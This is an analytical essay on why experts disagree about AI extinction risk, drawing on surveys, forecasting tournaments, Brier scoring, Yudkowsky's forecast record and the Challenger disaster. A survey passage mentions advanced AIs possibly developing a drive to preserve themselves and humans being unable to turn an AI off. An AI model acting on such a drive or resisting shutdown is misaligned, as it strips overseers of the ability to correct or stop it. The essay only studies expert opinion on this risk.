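Newcomers are easier to persuade. In March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a talk at Harvard, then discussed counterarguments raised by the physicist Greg Kestin. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

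| Had already heard about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The experts were ten members of the public who called themselves experts, and the 20% is two people. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker helped write the study. Still, the pattern is believable, because a good argument persuades people most the first time they hear it.

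### Ignorance, money or expectations?

Lack of exposure to the arguments probably explains why some researchers have never thought much about the danger. It can't explain the views of LeCun, who has argued about it in public for years, or of superforecasters who still put the risk near 0.1% after 80 hours of work.

LeCun's company gives him an obvious financial reason to oppose a slowdown, but he was a sceptic before he had it. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that he was raising $1 billion for the company. The superforecasters were among the most sceptical people anyone has surveyed, and most were not AI experts, so they had no AI careers to protect. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, averaging 3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale. At most 18 respondents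 were from industry, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The sceptics make the same accusation against the other side. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism. Michael I. Jordan, another machine learning pioneer, told Cerf in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026) that many of the young people at AI companies aren't really engineers, and that those who resign get attention, feel virtuous and keep their stock options. He was answering a question about Jacob Coxon, a researcher whose post about leaving Anthropic in September 2026 got 24 million views, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

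The attention also brought Coxon personal attacks. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) thinks Coxon's fear of extinction within five years is unfounded, but defends him against strangers who lied about his career and called him a political operative. People who move the other way also lose friends. Fortune reported that when Besiroglu announced Mechanize, the head of the campaign group PauseAI US told him, "You are a traitor."

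Hinton gained a far larger audience by changing his mind, and Clark gained very little. Someone's standing depends on which group they want to impress, so both converts and sceptics can have selfish reasons for what they say. Motives are therefore a poor guide to who is right. Peers do seem to matter, since both groups in the forecasting study said they would learn a lot about the risk if their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. That could be loyalty, or a sensible guess that those peers would have learnt something new.

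Different expectations explain more of the disagreement than ignorance or money does. The safety researchers in Field's survey agreed much more than the academics that existing methods can produce AGI (3.57 against 2.40 out of five), and much less that we can always turn an AI off (1.29 against 2.93). The two groups differed only slightly on whether advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves (3.71 against 3.35). There were at most about ten safety researchers, so the exact figures don't mean much, but gaps of more than a point are hard to attribute to chance. They also match the views of LeCun, who expects slow progress and good engineering to keep AI under control.

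*Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast and similarly concludes that they are mainly about causes and predictions, not morality. Hinton and Bengio fit this pattern well, because they first revised their estimates of when AGI would arrive, and their values hardly changed.

Expectations about speed don't fully explain who changed their minds, however. Ben Goertzel expects superintelligence soon but isn't persuaded that it will probably be deadly. Sutton agrees with many worried people that humans will lose control of the future, but he thinks humans should be proud of what replaces them. Their disagreement is mainly about whether that outcome is bad, which no new model or benchmark could settle.

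## Does building AI make someone a good judge of its danger?

If building AI made people good judges of its danger, the most experienced builders should agree more than they do. Hinton and LeCun have each worked on neural networks for about 40 years or more. Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and LeCun isn't worried, so at least one of them is judging badly. One way to find out which is to check how their earlier forecasts turned out.

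### How to score a forecaster

The usual method comes from Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. A forecaster gives an event a probability *f* between 0 and 1. Afterwards the outcome *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the squared gap between them,

*(f − o)²*

averaged over all the forecasts. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who says 50% every time always gets 0.25.

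Suppose it rains on eight days out of ten.

| Forecast of rain | Score on each rainy day | Score on each dry day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% every day | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 80% every day | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 50% every day | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% on the rainy days, 10% on the dry ones | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The forecaster who says 80% every day is perfectly calibrated and scores better than the one who is always sure. The last forecaster scores far better than either by knowing which days will be dry, so a good Brier score takes knowledge as well as calibration.

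Because the error is squared, you also get the best expected score by stating the chance you believe, without exaggerating or hedging. If you believe the chance is *q* but announce *f*, your expected score is (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *f* equals *q*.

Forecasts of human extinction can't be scored this way, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened. While humanity survives, whoever gave the lowest probability always looks best. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. Humanity has a 37% chance of surviving a century if the first is right and a 90% chance if the second is, so even a hundred safe years would favour the second forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1.

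So people score forecasts about other things, such as when AI will reach a given level, what it will be able to do, and whether it will cause smaller harms. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that included all three kinds. The median forecast among its 421 participants was that AI would score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, and the best score was 40.7%. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

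The forecasters did worse on danger. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. They average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but the forecasters could extrapolate from past test scores in mathematics and had nothing as good for weapons. Three-quarters of them also gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction, which no result from 2025 can test.

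### Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky has made public forecasts since the 1990s, so his record can be checked. In 2022 he wrote that humanity could hope for little more than to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, replied in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject. He thought Yudkowsky's record was mixed at best and showed a habit of stating dramatic views too confidently.

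Garfinkel's clearest example is nanotechnology. In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote of "the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" and guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", but it didn't. Garfinkel also cites the institute's forecast that it would build a superhuman AI by about 2010, and its praise for Flare, the programming language it cancelled in 2003. According to its documentation, Flare would offer solutions to problems that programmers could not realistically solve in any other language.

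Another example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, in which he pictured a small team in a basement using little computing power to build an AI that would soon remake the world. Hanson said this would require economic output to grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in a week. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. Garfinkel thought such a claim needed very strong arguments and that Yudkowsky's were weak. The claim looks even less plausible given how much computing power and text modern AI has needed, though it won't be settled until somebody builds AGI.

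One objection is that Garfinkel chose the examples because they were bad. He calls them "cherry-picked" himself, and he expected a full review to give a better impression. The objection is a good one, because a list of wrong forecasts doesn't show how often the person was wrong. Someone who makes 200 forecasts at 90% confidence, and is perfectly calibrated, will still be wrong about 20 times, which is enough errors for a critical essay.

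Defenders also object that much of the list dates from Yudkowsky's youth. He was about 20 when he wrote about nanotechnology, and his website asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Garfinkel answered that Yudkowsky had taken the nanotechnology view seriously enough to help found an institute based on it. The objection also doesn't cover the later examples. Yudkowsky was in his late twenties when he debated Hanson, and as late as 2005 he was recruiting for a very small team of brilliant programmers to build AGI.

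Some of Yudkowsky's forecasts have held up better. He said AGI would matter enormously when hardly anyone else thought so. Hanson, his opponent in 2008, had praised Cyc, a hand-built collection of common-sense knowledge that Garfinkel concedes now looks like a dead end. In early 2022 Yudkowsky gave AI more than a 16% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected smoother progress, gave it less than 8%. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. At 16% and 8%, their Brier scores would be 0.71 and 0.85, which are both poor, though Yudkowsky's is better.

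### Where "2008 or 2010" came from

The 2010 forecast that Garfinkel quotes was made in 2001: the institute's AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". It is easy to confuse with the date in Yudkowsky's plan of January 2000, which he offered as a deadline for beating nanotechnology and said wasn't the most likely date.

The forecast goes back at least to a mailing-list message of 17 January 2001. Another subscriber, Jim Fehlinger, had remarked that Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity kept getting closer, from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky replied that the range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 was now "so ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity" that Fehlinger could rely on that date.

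His main reason was that he used to imagine the whole human race pooling its computers to build a seed AI, but had since "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" using a cluster of ordinary machines. He had also cut his estimate of the computing needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Brain cells fire only about 200 times a second, so he thought the brain needed so many of them mostly to make up for their slowness. He also said that nanotechnology and other fields had advanced faster than he expected, and that he now asked by what date he would need to act.

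Yudkowsky's forecasts of the Singularity were better before he thought he knew how to build the machine. His main reason for changing them was one that only someone with his own design could have had, and it made them worse. The year 2025 has passed without a Singularity, and 2035 could still turn out to be about right.

It is hard to say how much worse, because Yudkowsky gave no probabilities. In the next sentence, the institute called the forecast "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding, and one defender thought the range was more like a 70% interval than a 90% one. If Yudkowsky had given a 70% chance of success by 2020, his Brier score would be 0.49, and at 90% it would be 0.81. He has since written that almost nobody around him in 1999 put probabilities on such things.

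### Two errors that cancel

Nearly all these misses are errors about capabilities. The nanotechnology and the institute's AI were never built, so nobody found out whether armies would have misused the nanotechnology or what the AI would have done. Yudkowsky's record is therefore a reason to distrust his dates and his ideas about how AGI will arrive. It is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would be deadly, although someone overconfident about one thing may well be overconfident about another.

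Some invented numbers show how little a failed project can reveal about harm. Two builders look at the same early project.

| | First builder | Second builder |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it succeeds | 50% | one in a million |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 0% | 90% |
| Total risk | 0 | 0.9 in a million |

The two totals are almost the same. Suppose the second builder is right about both factors, the project fails, and nobody gets hurt. If we score their forecasts of catastrophe, the first builder gets a perfect 0 and the second gets about 8 × 10⁻¹³. The first builder scores very slightly better despite being wrong about both factors.

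Twenty years later, computers and methods have improved, and both builders now correctly put the chance of success at 80%. The second builder's overall estimate of the danger rises to 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. The first builder's is still 0.8 × 0, or zero.

In general, let *p* be the true chance of success, *h* the true chance of catastrophe if the project succeeds, and *g* the builder's guess at *h*. Once the builder has *p* right, the error that remains in the total risk is

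*p × (h − g)*

The first builder's 90-point error about harm makes no practical difference when *p* is one in a million, but when *p* is 80%, it leads him to overlook a 72% risk. He may also feel that he has become a better forecaster because he has admitted his early optimism and learnt to follow the evidence about what AI can do, even though he has learnt nothing about harm.

The formula applies to pessimists too. If the true chance of catastrophe were 2%, the total risk would be 1.6%, and the second builder's 72% would be far too high. So the example is a reason to check estimates of harm once AGI looks likely, even if nobody needed to check them while AGI was a fantasy, rather than evidence that AI is dangerous.

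Hinton is in a better position than the first builder because he was already pessimistic about what a working AGI might do when he brought his timeline forward in 2023. Shane Legg's forecast of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 may prove accurate, but that won't show whether 5% or 50% was the better estimate of the chance of extinction. OpenAI's false alarm about GPT-2 was a rare harm forecast that people could check fairly soon, because the model already existed and the predicted harms were small enough to survive.

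### What builders get practice at

Experts in some jobs have much better judgement than experts in others, mostly because their tasks differ. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reproduces a list of conditions under which experts do well: the task repeats, the problem can be broken into parts, experts agree about what they are looking at and, most importantly, feedback arrives quickly.

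When builders predict what an AI model will be able to do, they can train it and find out within days or weeks. So they should be good at predicting the next step in capability, and some have been. Yudkowsky himself credits Demis Hassabis with foreseeing that deep learning would work and could master Go, and Dario Amodei with foreseeing that larger models would lead to GPT-2 and GPT-3 instead of ceasing to improve. But nobody gets this kind of practice at predicting whether a superintelligence would kill people.

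Builders have not been good at predicting when AGI will arrive, another question without quick feedback. Armstrong and colleagues studied 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Leaving out dates after 2100, the experts' predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27. More than a third of all the dated predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were made. The predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern.

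The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, shows that builders can misjudge their own field. Its organisers included John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, who knew as much about thinking machines as anyone alive. They thought ten men working for two months could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, predicted that the optimism would fade because computers couldn't cope with ambiguity and context. He was right for several decades. Anyone who had relied on credentials to decide whom to believe would have chosen wrongly, though these are famous cases and may not be typical.

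### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which later ran the eight-week debate between concerned and sceptical forecasters, held a larger contest. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much, although everyone had an incentive to share their best arguments.

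The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. But experts on nuclear weapons and biological risks, who had no special knowledge of AI, gave 2%, and the confidence intervals for the two groups of experts overlap a great deal. So the gap between superforecasters and AI experts seems to have less to do with knowledge of AI than with being the sort of person who studies catastrophes professionally.

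The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved by 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Scores on MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
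| Scores on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better here, which fits the idea that people who know a technology can see its next steps more clearly, but they weren't better overall. Both groups expected far too much progress in cheap green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts expected even more than the superforecasters. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. The individual forecasters were much more accurate than members of the public, but they didn't beat the simple methods of predicting no change or extending the current trend.

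The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to believe, but the most accurate quarter of forecasters gave much the same estimates of existential risk as the least accurate. This isn't surprising if the short-term questions mostly tested knowledge of capabilities and trends. The superforecasters' bad results on AI are a reason to doubt their timelines and so, to some extent, their 0.38% risk estimate, but they don't show that the superforecasters were wrong about what a powerful AI would do.

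### What AI researchers say

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey to ask AI researchers for probabilities. The survey, conducted in October 2023, covered 2,778 people who had recently published at leading venues. One question asked how things would turn out if machines could eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad result, such as human extinction. The mean was 9%, and 38% gave at least 10%. Answers varied little with seniority.

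When asked more directly about extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, respondents gave median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. For the version that Kestin and Soares later adapted for their Harvard audience, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very large estimates.

This survey shows something close to the two-factor problem. In 2016, researchers gave human-level machines an even chance of arriving by 2061. Their estimate was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. But their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, if such machines existed, was 5% in all three surveys. That estimate may still be right, though having less time to prepare is one reason to think it should have risen. The mean estimate instead fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023.

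The exact figures aren't very reliable. Researchers who gave a year for a 50% chance of human-level machines put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. A job is just a collection of tasks, yet the survey's date for machines able to do every task was 2047 and its date for machines able to do every job was 2116. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) mentions an earlier survey in which rewording the question changed people's estimates of existential risk by a factor of 750,000.

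Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of its questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics refused for the same reason, the result would be too high. However, Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates.

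A University College London survey, sent to more than 4,000 researchers, avoided the problem by asking, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. These results can be consistent with the other survey's, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fake news that is already here. Builders as a group don't appear sure of disaster or of safety in either survey.

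Experts have also continued to underestimate AI since 2023. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on its panel expected AI to reach 33% on a very hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. Before that survey closed, an Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The same experts' median date for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2050.

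A well-calibrated group should be surprised about equally often in both directions. If it keeps being surprised in the same direction, it should adjust its forecasts more than it has. But a group's average hides the members who were right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. If that counts as AI solving it, the first group's Brier score is 0.04 and the second's is 0.49 (lower is better).

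### Engineers, managers and the Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman found a similar disagreement in 1986, when he helped investigate the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven. In an appendix to the official report, he wrote that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that, at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

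NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia. If the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of loss per flight was right, the chance of losing at least two was about 39%. If the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right, it was less than one in a million. Both groups were building the Shuttle, but the engineers, who worked more closely with the hardware, judged its risk far better.

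The engineers had good reasons for their estimates, because solid-fuel rockets had flown thousands of times and some had exploded. Rubber seals like the ones that failed on Challenger had been damaged on earlier flights, but those flights had landed safely, so the managers concluded that the damage was tolerable. Feynman compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

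AI builders who feel reassured because nothing terrible has happened yet are making the same mistake as NASA's managers. But the comparison doesn't show which AI builders to trust, because nobody has a record of thousands of superintelligences to check their estimates against. The two cases also differ in that NASA's managers gave the low risk estimates, while some of the highest estimates in AI come from people who run companies. Amodei's 25% is five times the median researcher's estimate. Several of these executives founded their companies because they were afraid of AI, but a company may also benefit when people think its product is very powerful.

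### Does a change of mind count for or against someone?

A reversal can be a sign of good judgment. A person who has held both views probably knows the best arguments for each, and has shown that they can change their mind in response to evidence. Armstrong and colleagues list a lack of theoretical rigidity among the signs of a good forecaster. A reversal also means more if the person gave up a plan or a reputation to make it, since people rarely do that without a strong reason.

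On the other hand, the person has just admitted to being badly wrong about the subject on which they now want to be believed. Unless they have also changed how they think, they reached the new view the same way they reached the old one.

When a builder turns against their own work, that is weaker evidence of danger if they change their mind easily. Suppose careful builders turn against their work 40% of the time if it is dangerous and 10% of the time if it isn't. When one of them does so, the odds that the work is dangerous quadruple. If a more excitable builder turns against the work 40% of the time either way, their reversal is no evidence of danger. It therefore helps to know whether the person has ever decided that some other danger was smaller than they had thought.

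Yudkowsky's change of mind in 2002 is a mixed case. He gave up a plan he had worked on for years because of an argument, without waiting for a disaster. But he was as certain after the change as before it. In 1999 he thought nanotechnology was almost certain to be used to destroy the world, and by 2022 he thought the same of AGI. Garfinkel complains that Yudkowsky's essays about his early mistakes explain why he neglected alignment, but not why he was so sure about nanotechnology or AGI by 2010. Yudkowsky has since said that he was simply wrong then, and that being plainly wrong helped him notice it. He dislikes it when people treat their own youthful mistakes as proof that nobody else could do better.

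Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who thinks Yudkowsky is overconfident, still disagreed with Garfinkel about how much he should count. Ngo argued that people who break new ground will always have a mixed record, and that cautious people have clean ones because they never said anything bold. He would correct for the overconfidence and keep the ideas. Suppose a project is useful only if Yudkowsky's main claims are right, which Yudkowsky thinks 90% likely and everyone else 10%. Ngo would halve the 90% and give the result 30% of the weight:

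*0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%*

This makes the project about twice as promising as it would be if nobody listened to Yudkowsky, and Ngo thought a factor of two rarely changes a decision about funding research.

Garfinkel replied that being original and being well calibrated are different things, and that it matters a lot whether the chance of doom is 5% or 99%. Another reader gave the example of work to prevent a deadly pandemic. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, that work matters in only one in 10,000 possible futures, and almost all the money for it should go elsewhere. If the chance is 50%, the work keeps half its value. Ngo is right about where to look for ideas, but Garfinkel's objection holds because a person deciding whether to build AGI needs a well-calibrated estimate of the danger.

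If people get credit for changing their minds, they should get it whether they become more worried or less. Anyone who trusts Hinton more because he became afraid in 2023 should give some of the same credit to Jack Clark, who helped warn about GPT-2 and later decided he had been too sure.
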